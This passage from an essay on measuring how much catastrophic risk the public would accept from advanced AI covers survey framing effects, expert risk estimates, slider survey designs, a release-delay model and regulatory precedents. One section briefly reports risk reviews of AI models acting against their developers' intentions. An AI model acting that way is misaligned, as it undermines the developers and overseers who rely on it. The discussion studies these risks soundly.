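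This is useful to campaigners but is weak evidence about tolerance. A person might refuse any risk of extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs than one about extinction, perhaps because the jobs petition seems more likely to help. The method also produces only relative scores, so the theme in last place could still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one unpopular message can distort a theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

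### People who refuse to answer

Framing can also change who takes part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 responded. Half of the respondents who were asked about extinction or a similarly bad outcome put the chance at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

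Another researcher, Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include that question.

Grace is right that the question is worth asking, but refusals like Dietterich's could bias the answer. Suppose that for every ten researchers who responded, two others refused because of the framing and would have answered below 5%. Including them would lower the share answering 5% or more from 50% to 42%. We don't know how many researchers actually refused because of the framing, and some ignored the survey for unrelated reasons, such as having too much email.

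A neutral invitation can reduce the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advertised their survey to voters as being about "societal issues", so people couldn't easily join or avoid it because of their views on AI. They told the AI researchers what the survey was about, and only 120 of the 8,000 they emailed agreed to take part.

Experts who do answer may be less sensitive to wording than the public. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question and got similar answers. The median was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years. That is reassuring if researchers expect most of the danger within a century, but it could also mean that they ignored the time limit. The median was 10% for a version about extinction caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way that AI could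 cause extinction, so that median should have been no higher than the others. These results don't show how researchers would respond to a list of rare events.

### Do people have a limit before anyone asks?

Psychologists and economists explain these shifts in two ways. On one view, people have never thought about how much AI risk to accept, so they construct a preference while answering from whatever is in front of them, including the scale, the examples and the previous question. Different wordings then lead to different preferences, and none of them is the real one. On the other view, people already have a preference, but a bad question measures it poorly, and a better question would get closer to it.

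Existing studies give some support to both. Andersson, Hole and Svensson, in *Valuation of small and multiple health risks*, found that the value people placed on reducing the risk of death from unsafe food or water depended heavily on the survey's design. They concluded that this casts doubt on such values in general. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that answers are insensitive because surveys often use changes in risk too small to mean anything to people. If so, larger changes should produce more sensible answers.

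Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) write that the probabilities people state in national surveys predict what happens to some extent, despite known biases. People can therefore have real beliefs that a survey measures imperfectly. But these surveys often ask respondents about their own lives, such as their health or retirement, which people know much more about than about advanced AI.

Several tests could help to tell the two explanations apart. In one, researchers would ask the same people for a limit in percentages and, a few weeks later, in odds. Suppose Maya accepts 2% and Tom 1%, and later Maya accepts 1 in 10 million and Tom 1 in 20 million. Both limits are far lower in odds, but Maya's is still twice Tom's. If most people kept their place in the order like this, they would seem to have a stable attitude that the scale distorts. If the order were scrambled, they would probably be making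 up their answers each time.

Researchers could also show people their two conflicting answers and let them settle on one. Half would start with percentages and half with odds. If both groups ended up near the same limit, that would support the idea that people have a preference but need help to express it. If the final limit still depended on which format came first, the survey would be creating the preference. The talk at Harvard could serve as a similar test if researchers randomly assigned newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally capable sceptic. If their limits moved just as easily in either direction and were back where they started a month later, those limits would mean little.

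Karger suggests testing formats on risks whose probability is known, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. This could show which format best measures people's beliefs about probability, but not which best measures their tolerance, because there is no correct answer to how much risk a person should accept. To compare formats on tolerance, researchers would have to check whether a person's stated limit predicts their other choices, such as how they vote on an actual proposal.

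The most plausible explanation so far is that many people have a rough attitude, such as "very unlikely" or "be careful", and choose a number only when they have to answer a survey question. This would explain why some of them picked the lowest number on the list, whatever it was. Their attitude may be fairly stable even though the number changes with the question.

The table lists the main changes and how good the evidence is for each.

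| Change in the question | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds with a list of rare events, instead of percentages | Lower perceived risk | From 2% to 1 in 30 million | Tested on AI; very large shift, but two changes made together |
| A percentage instead of words | Higher perceived risk | 66% "not at all likely"; median of 15% | AI; weak, from two separate surveys |
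| Slider starting at zero | Probably lower ratings | Not measured | Used for AI, but never compared with another start in that survey |
| Deaths instead of lives saved | Fewer people choose the certain outcome | From 72% to 22%, and from 68% to 23% | Strong for a disease problem; not shown for AI risk limits |
| Benefits named | Probably more risk accepted | Not measured | No clear AI experiment |
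| Risk to oneself instead of others | No clear change in where to put the car | Too small to detect | Moderate for driving; not shown for AI |
| Risk imposed instead of chosen | Possibly less risk accepted | Uncertain | Weak; from other risks |
| One large disaster instead of many small accidents | Usually no extra aversion | 13 of 19 results show acceptance, three aversion | Moderate below 1,000 deaths; very weak for extinction |
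| After a talk about AI risk | Higher perceived risk | 6 points overall, 12 among people who knew a little | AI; small, self-selected audience and no comparison group |
| Jobs or children instead of extinction | More willingness to act | Relative ranking only | Moderate for AI campaigning; doesn't measure tolerance |
| Different versions of the extinction question for AI researchers | No change with a time limit; higher when the question was about losing control | Medians of 5% and 10% | AI; random assignment, but only modest changes in wording |

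## Could the driving survey be adapted to AI deployment?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey in which the public uses a slider to choose an acceptable level of risk from advanced AI. The Australian survey that Noetel reported asked the most relevant question, about delaying advanced AI to make a catastrophe less likely, but respondents could only react to delays the researchers had chosen. Kieslich and colleagues had people write down the risks and benefits of legal AI before rating the balance between them. This probably made people think harder about the trade-off, but it didn't show the highest probability of harm they would accept.

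In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe ways of developing a technology. One aim was to test whether they chose safety more often when the maximum private risk was 90% than when it was 60%. An experiment like this can show how competing developers might behave, but not how much risk the public would accept from them.

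### How the two problems differ

| Feature | Positioning a self-driving car | Releasing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | People in two or three vehicles | Possibly everyone alive, and future generations |
| What the choice does | Mostly moves risk from one vehicle to another | Adds a risk for everyone |
| Probabilities | The researchers set them, and engineers can estimate them for real traffic | Experts disagree, and there is no record to check |
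| Reversing the harm | Deaths are permanent, but engineers can change the rule | Extinction would leave nobody to change anything |
| Who gains | Whichever road user gets more room | Developers, users, and people whose lives AI might save |

The second row shows the biggest problem with copying the driving survey directly. When respondents moved the yellow car away from one vehicle, the people in that vehicle became safer. If the public takes on a risk from AI, nobody else necessarily becomes safer, so the second vehicle has no obvious equivalent in an AI survey.

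Delaying the release is a closer match because it does move danger between groups. A longer delay can make AI safer for everyone alive when it arrives, but people who die in the meantime lose the chance of being saved by it. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models this choice for AI far more capable than humans. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his analysis, old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier release than young and comfortable people.

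The best time to release AI could differ greatly between people. Suppose that AI would end deaths from disease and ageing, and that the chance of its release killing everyone is 5% now and falls tenfold with every ten years of delay. Someone with a 0.1% chance of dying each year, roughly that of a young adult, is most likely to survive and benefit if the release is almost 11 years away. For someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying, the best delay is less than a year. At 10%, which is typical of people in their late 80s, the best choice is immediate release.

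Survey answers may not follow this pattern. As Bostrom points out, a grandparent might want a longer delay for a grandchild's sake, and some people care about generations not yet born. People may also disagree about how dangerous AI is, or give the answer they think sounds best. Researchers should therefore record respondents' age and health, but shouldn't treat an 80-year-old who wants to wait as confused.

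Some versions of the driving survey put respondents in the yellow car, so the person choosing the position shared the danger. With advanced AI, the people making the decision may be less exposed than everyone else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of these risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. They rated those developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

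Reversibility also affects what a survey should ask. We can't learn from extinction by trial and error, so most of the learning has to happen before release. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from a fixed release date to a rule to release sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. A respondent could reasonably object that they can't choose how many years to wait without knowing the test results.

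### How far apart are the experts?

A slider for AI risk has to show respondents a probability, and the number depends heavily on which experts the researchers consult. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused democracy to collapse worldwide.

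Assuming companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" safety measures, that figure fell to 12%.

The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual answers vary much more, so the narrow interval doesn't mean that the experts nearly agree. If all 120 experts who listed dangerous capabilities among their areas of expertise rated this risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that many experts gave low figures while a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues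 write that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

Other estimates are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

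A questionnaire could accurately cite an expert estimate of 21.5%, 1% or 0.08% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined, since a $100 billion economic loss is far more likely than the deaths of 800 million people. The 21.5% is also an average, which a few high answers can pull up, while the other two figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel were specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

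None of these numbers is a neutral choice, so researchers should randomly assign respondents to see different probabilities of the same carefully defined harm. They should also ask whether respondents believe the figure they are given, because some would probably consider an expert estimate too high and answer as if the real risk were lower. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median member of the public put the chance at 35%, compared with 62% for the experts.

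### First illustration: a medical screening model

It is easier to start with an AI system that has known error rates. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI model to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. The model gives each person a score, and the hospital calls back everyone who scores above a cut-off. Respondents move a slider to set the cut-off, and two grids of human figures show how many cancers the hospital would miss and how many healthy people it would call back.

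| Cut-off | Missed cancers | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50 | 60 | – |
| High | 31 | 225 | 9 |
| Medium | 16 | 660 | 29 |
| Low | 7 | 1,570 | 101 |
| Very low | 2 | 3,050 | 296 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Someone who chooses the medium cut-off would accept 29 false alarms, but not 101, to find one more cancer. The driving survey couldn't produce an exchange rate like this.

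To test scope sensitivity, the researchers could tell another group that only 50 of the 10,000 people have cancer. Each step down the table would then find half as many extra cancers for about the same number of false alarms, so the exchange rates would double. Someone willing to accept 50 false alarms per extra cancer found should choose the medium cut-off in the first version and the high one in the second, where moving down to medium would add about 58 false alarms per extra cancer found. If most people choose the same cut-off in both versions, the survey fails the test.

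The slider shows the balance people want between two kinds of error, but they could choose the medium cut-off and still think the model is too unreliable to use. The survey therefore needs a second question about whether the hospital should use the model at the chosen cut-off or continue with radiologists alone, whose error rates respondents would also see. If respondents choose the model, the researchers could use the threshold technique, lowering the model's accuracy until respondents reject it. This would give a limit such as "no more than 20 missed cancers per 10,000 people screened".

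This problem is similar to the driving one in most important ways. Changing the cut-off shifts harm between people with cancer and healthy people who might get a false alarm. Respondents don't know which group they will be in, so they have a reason to consider both. Researchers can measure the error rates on past scans, and the hospital can change the cut-off if the results are worse than expected. A missed cancer may be fatal, but a follow-up test can usually correct a false alarm. Researchers can also check whether people who say they accept a setting actually come for screening when the hospital uses it.

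### Second illustration: years of delay

The other design applies the slider to catastrophic risk. It uses the numbers in Noetel's delay question, where waiting ten years cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, but lets respondents choose any delay. The question doesn't give the risk for the years in between, so assume that it falls by the same proportion every year:

risk after *t* years = 5% × 10^(−*t*/10)

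The risk is then 5% today, about 1.6% after five years and 0.5% after ten. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and would happen on release or not at all. Suppose also that AI would save 10 million lives a year once released, about a sixth of the 62 million yearly deaths that Bostrom's daily figure implies. These assumptions are illustrative.

Without any delay, expected deaths from a catastrophe are 5% of 8 billion, or 400 million. Each year of delay costs 10 million lives that AI would have saved. In millions, the total is

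expected deaths = 400 × 10^(−*t*/10) + 10 × *t*

The first term falls with time and the second rises. At the start, waiting reduces the first term at a rate of 400 × ln(10)/10, or about 92 million deaths a year. This rate shrinks along with the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until it saves lives no faster than it costs them:

92.1 × 10^(−*t*/10) = 10

*t* = 10 × log₁₀(92.1/10) ≈ 9.6 years

If AI would save 30 million lives a year, the same calculation gives

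*t* = 10 × log₁₀(92.1/30) ≈ 4.9 years

In the first version, a delay of 9.6 years leads to about 140 million expected deaths, compared with 400 million for immediate release. A 50-year delay, which most of the Australian respondents supported, leads to about 500 million, more than not waiting at all. Waiting 8 or 12 years instead of 9.6 adds only about 3 to 5 million expected deaths, so researchers shouldn't count those answers as mistakes.

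They matter more when the benefits change. Someone who chooses 9.6 years in both versions fails the scope test, because their answer doesn't change when the number of lives saved triples. In the second version, that choice accepts about 56 million more expected deaths than necessary.

This test works even if people disagree about how bad extinction is. Suppose Leila thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the 8 billion deaths alone, because it would also prevent future generations from living. Her best delay is ten years longer in each version, at 19.6 and 14.9 years, but the difference is still 4.8 years. Anyone who minimises expected deaths, however much extra weight they give extinction, should change their preferred delay by that amount between versions, unless they already wanted immediate release in one of them.

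Someone who counts years of life rather than deaths might wait longer to release AI, because many of the people AI would save are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a later release too, since centuries of extra life then count for less. It favours an earlier release if life after AI would be much better than life now, because impatient people want those improvements sooner.

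Someone with a reasonable position can fail the test. Omar thinks nobody should release AI until the risk is below 0.5%, however many lives it would save, so he chooses a ten-year delay in both versions. To distinguish him from someone who ignored the numbers, the researchers also have to change the starting risk. The table shows the best delay in years for people who minimise expected deaths and for Omar. The 2% and 10% risks match the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2100, although those were for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

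| Starting risk | AI saves 10 million lives a year | AI saves 30 million lives a year | Omar's fixed limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Within each column the delays differ, but the risk that remains at release is the same, at 0.54% in the first column, 1.6% in the second and 0.5% in the third. So the most useful result of this survey would be the remaining risk, which researchers can calculate from the delay a person chooses. A person with a stable limit should end up at about the same remaining risk whether the survey starts them at 2%, 5% or 10%. This also makes disagreement among experts less of an obstacle, because the public's limit doesn't have to depend on which expert is right.

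### What the delay slider leaves out

The result depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, waiting would at first save only 9.2 million lives a year, fewer than the 10 million lost by waiting, so immediate release would minimise expected deaths. If a questionnaire just said "catastrophe", respondents could have different death tolls in mind and would be answering different questions.

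Respondents also need to know how quickly the risk falls. Bostrom found that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early release, and the illustration shows the same pattern. With a 5% starting risk and 10 million lives saved a year, the best delay is 3.3 years if the risk takes two years to fall tenfold and 14.6 years if it takes 30. If it takes a century, the best choice is to release AI at once, because waiting lowers the risk too slowly. Someone who drags the slider to zero may therefore expect safety research to progress very quickly or hardly at all.

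A delay could also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might go wrong: work could continue in secret, move to less careful countries or shift to the military, and enforcing the pause could require an oppressive system of control. A respondent who expects any of this has good reason to reject a delay that looks attractive on the slider. It would be better to ask respondents afterwards how much they think a delay would help than to tell them to assume that it works, which some would find as hard to believe as the stated risk.

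The benefits are just as uncertain. Bostrom considers AI that could extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Releasing it immediately would increase life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97%. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and many people would reject the calculation for that reason. But the calculation shows why naming a different benefit could change the limit far more than any improvement to the slider.

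"Delay" could also mean either that a government slows development now or that developers finish the system and hold it back while they test it. Respondents who pictured different kinds of delay wouldn't be answering the same question. Bostrom argues that the second kind is often more valuable, because researchers learn quickly once they can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years, so a slider marked only in whole years couldn't record a preference for six months.

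### A test plan

A first study of the delay slider could randomly assign 3,000 people to the six combinations of starting risk and lives saved in the table, with 500 in each. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 12 years, the difference between the two benefit levels would have a margin of error of about 0.9 years, small enough to distinguish the predicted 4.8 years from no difference. A pilot should check the standard deviation, because answers on a slider that runs to 50 years could vary much more.

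The driving survey allowed only people who passed its comprehension checks to answer. An AI survey also needs these checks, but it should show people who answer incorrectly a worked example, let them try again, and then let everyone continue. Researchers should publish the results for the whole sample alongside those for people who passed the first time, so that policymakers can see whether the two groups want very different limits. Researchers must also allow for losing participants for other reasons. Of the 858 people who began the survey by Kieslich and colleagues, only 488 were in the final analysis.

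The survey should randomize the format of the risk and the range of the slider. Half of the respondents would see the risk as a percentage and half as odds with a fixed denominator, such as 50 in 1,000. Half would have a slider that ends at 20 years and half one that ends at 50. The marker would appear only after the respondent clicks on the scale, so that no starting position influences the answer. Everyone would see one bar for the chance of catastrophe and another for the lives lost by waiting, but no bar for total expected deaths. If the total were on the screen, many people would look for its lowest point, and the survey would measure how well they could find it.

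The slider should have buttons next to it for "release now", "never" and "don't know". Researchers should report the median delay, counting "never" as longer than any number on the scale rather than as 50 years. If more than half of respondents choose "never", the median is "never", which would be an important finding. A follow-up question could ask people who choose "never" whether any level of risk would be low enough. The results should also include the share who answer "don't know", since leaving them out would make public opinion look firmer than it is.

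About a month later, the researchers would interview the same people again. Half would get the same version, and half would switch from percentages to odds or vice versa. The first group would show how much answers change even when the format stays the same, and any extra change in the second group would be due to the format.

The researchers should register in advance which results would count as failure. The following limits are judgment calls, but they are reasonable starting points:

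- The median delay differs by less than 2.4 years between the two benefit levels, which is half the predicted difference.
- Changing only the format or the end of the slider moves the median by more than three years. Over three years the risk in this example halves, so the remaining risk that people seem to accept would change by a factor of two.
- In the second interview, fewer than half of the people who get the same version choose a delay within three years of their first answer.
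- More than a third of respondents choose "don't know" or say that they didn't believe the figures.

If people ignore the benefits but respond to the starting risk as the table predicts, many may have a fixed limit like Omar's. If they respond to neither, the slider is only recording a general wish for more or less caution.

The screening survey could use almost the same plan, with the number of cancers in place of the starting risk. Unlike the delay survey, it would also have true error rates. Respondents could look at the model's results on past scans, so the researchers would have a much better answer for anyone who doubted the figures.

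### Which design could produce a usable limit?

The screening slider has a good chance of producing a calibrated tolerance. Its risks are large enough to show in a graphic, its answers are in the same units as the model's measured errors, and the scope test has clear predictions. It could still fail, because people sometimes ignore the numbers even for familiar risks. Even so, hospitals could learn something useful from it within a year or two.

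The delay slider is a harder case. It would express people's limit as a probability, which existing AI polls don't do. But that limit would apply only to the catastrophe, benefits and rate of safety progress described in the question, and nobody could check it against behaviour. The limit would also probably fail the test of equivalent wordings, because a new format and a list of examples greatly changed people's estimates of extinction risk. Even a stable limit of 0.5% wouldn't settle how long to wait, because the delay could be 6 years if the risk starts at 2% or 13 years if it starts at 10%.

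It therefore makes sense to run the screening survey first. If people can't give consistent answers with a slider when the error rates are known, we have little reason to expect better answers about a catastrophe. If they can, the delay survey would be worth the cost of interviewing 3,000 people twice, mainly to learn whether the public's limit responds at all to the size of the risk and the benefits.

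## Should survey answers set the limit?

Even a stable, well-measured answer from the public wouldn't show who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had numerical risk limits for decades and chose them without opinion surveys.

### How other industries chose their numbers

In US aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers and regulators derived this number from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

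(1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure rather than to the whole aircraft. Like Starr's method, the calculation uses the existing accident rate as a guide to what is acceptable, and passengers' only input was continuing to fly.

British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator at the time, published its reasoning in 1988 after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that it do so. It invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992, so the public could criticise the numbers, but officials still chose them.

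The Executive's upper limit for workers was a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times higher than its limit for people who have the risk imposed on them. Starr's allowance for voluntary risks was far larger, a factor of 1,000.

Anyone who copied these limits for AI would still have to choose which one to apply. The experienced forecasters whose estimates seem to be the basis for Noetel's 4,000-fold gap expected AI to cause about 590,000 deaths a year, an annual risk of 1 in 13,600 for each person alive. That is just inside the British limit for individuals. But the Executive also judged an accident that kills 50 people or more at one industrial site intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 2.1% over 75 years, or roughly 1 in 3,500 a year. That exceeds the Executive's limit for large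 accidents, even though the limit was written for accidents millions of times smaller.

### What AI developers have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%.

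The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance. Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10%, and no company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its definition is compatible with accepting a 1 in 10 chance of 5,000 deaths, which is 500 expected deaths, or only a 1 in a million chance, which is 0.005.

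Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

These scores measure what companies promise in the documents, so a company with good private practices could score badly. The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, whereas Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as in effect since 8 July 2026. The frequent revisions matter for who should set the limit, because a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

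Most developers use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that crossing the threshold shows harm is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. The open problems they list include how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms and how to turn consultation of affected people into concrete decisions.

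They also warn about judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, total risk can grow without any company breaking its rules. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after 20 releases could be almost seven times what it was at the start (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7). A limit on total risk would prevent this, whoever sets the limit.

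Experts don't want companies to set the limits alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the survey with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
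| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The experts supported public input, but less strongly than input from any other group on the list, including the companies. Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. A different sample might have answered differently, since most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and fewer than half of all invitees took part.

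The experts gave similar, mild support to justifying a risk threshold by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing one on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). That item concerned revealed preferences, and the questionnaire had no equivalent item about stated preferences. An open consultation alongside the survey added little evidence on this, as it attracted only 45 participants, who had to find it online and write free-text answers.

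### What number does "low" stand for?

Suppose the public's limit were known to be a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. To apply it, a regulator would need the developer's estimate of the risk as a probability, but developers tend to describe risk in words.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, concludes that models existing in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied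 on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic states its main claims in words such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low", without giving probabilities. The blogger thezvi quotes the reason for the overall rating in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The individual claims implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. This caution is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether it raised the implied probability by a factor of two or a hundred.

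Two of the claims show how much risk estimates can differ under the same wording. One is that severe misalignment across many situations, of a kind nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". The other is that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Suppose Priya takes these to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and an 80% chance of preventing the harm. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from this source is then 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. Daniel takes them to mean 5% and 60%, so his estimate is 5% × 40%, or 2%. Both accept the claims as worded, but under a public limit of 0.5%, the model would pass on Priya's reading and fail on Daniel's.

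A capability threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is a reason for more scrutiny, but it doesn't show how likely harm is.

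Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than settle them. The experts in the OECD survey were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Using a public survey to set a binding limit would therefore give its results more authority than many specialists would give a threshold they had chosen themselves.

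### Why the public's answer might count

In a 2003 article on the ethics of accepting risk, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a moral right not to have other people put them in danger. The right has exceptions, because otherwise nobody could drive. Others may expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, Nadia's neighbours may drive past her house because she may drive past theirs and they all benefit from having roads.

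Advanced AI doesn't clearly meet this condition. Someone who never uses it could die in a catastrophe it caused, while the developer's shareholders collect most of the profit. On Hansson's view, the people in danger must get a fair share of the benefits, even if the total benefits exceed the total harms. Asking them is an obvious way to find out whether they think they would.

A survey can't give consent on anyone's behalf. If 1,000 Australians accept a risk, the other 27 million or so still haven't agreed to it. Asking everyone individually wouldn't work either because, as Hansson has pointed out, each person would have a veto. Even if each resident of a town of 10,000 independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a project, the chance of all of them agreeing would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Survey answers are better understood as evidence about which terms people consider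 fair. Researchers could hold the risk constant and vary who gets the benefits, to see whether people who refuse when a company keeps the profits would accept if everyone shared them.

Krügel and Uhl argue for listening to laypeople because judgments that people make in advance, with time to reflect, carry more moral weight than split-second reactions. A driver who swerves to avoid a crash has no time to think, so the reaction is weak evidence of the driver's values, whereas someone has to write a self-driving car's rule in advance. The argument applies even better to AI, because a decision to release a model can take months. However, many people spent less than five minutes on the driving survey, so they may not have used the time they had to reflect. Experts and officials also make their judgments in advance, so the argument supports considered judgment in general more than the public's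 judgment in particular.

A more practical reason is that the alternatives also have problems. The experts in the OECD survey agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54), and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Members of the public have interests too, but few of them would make a lot of money from a particular release date.

### Why it might not

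The best-known objection was a response to the Moral Machine, a website that collected almost 40 million judgments about unavoidable crashes. In a 2019 letter to *Nature*, Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued that the experiment was "no basis for policymaking". Fischhoff had helped to pioneer surveys of acceptable risk in the 1970s, so he was hardly objecting to all public surveys.

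The Moral Machine has obvious weaknesses as a guide to policy. Its participants chose to visit the site, so they may not represent the public, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. With 40 million independent answers, random error would be under 0.02 percentage points, but the difference between visitors' answers and everyone else's could be a thousand times larger. Visitors also had to choose between certain deaths, a choice that a real car will rarely face.

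Even a perfect sample could favour an unfair rule. One of the strongest preferences on the site was for sparing the young over the old. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age or other personal features. If the commission was right that this is unfair discrimination, a larger majority in favour wouldn't make it fair.

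The Moral Machine's creators made the more modest claim that people who write the rules should at least know what the public thinks. That seems right, since a rule that most people find repugnant may not last. The German driving survey avoided some of the website's faults by asking about small risks and using a more representative sample. But it can't show that a rule ought to match what most people choose. That requires a further argument, such as one about fairness or consent.

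Another objection is that respondents don't know enough. The usual reply is that experts should estimate how likely the harm is and the public should say how much is too much, since that is a question of values that technical training doesn't answer. This division works fairly well for a screening program with a known error rate. The two questions are harder to separate for advanced AI, because a sensible limit depends on how large the benefits will be and how much safer a delay would make the system, and experts disagree about both. People may also have no firm limit until someone asks for one. That is a good reason to distrust a precise number from the public, although it doesn't make the experts' values any better.

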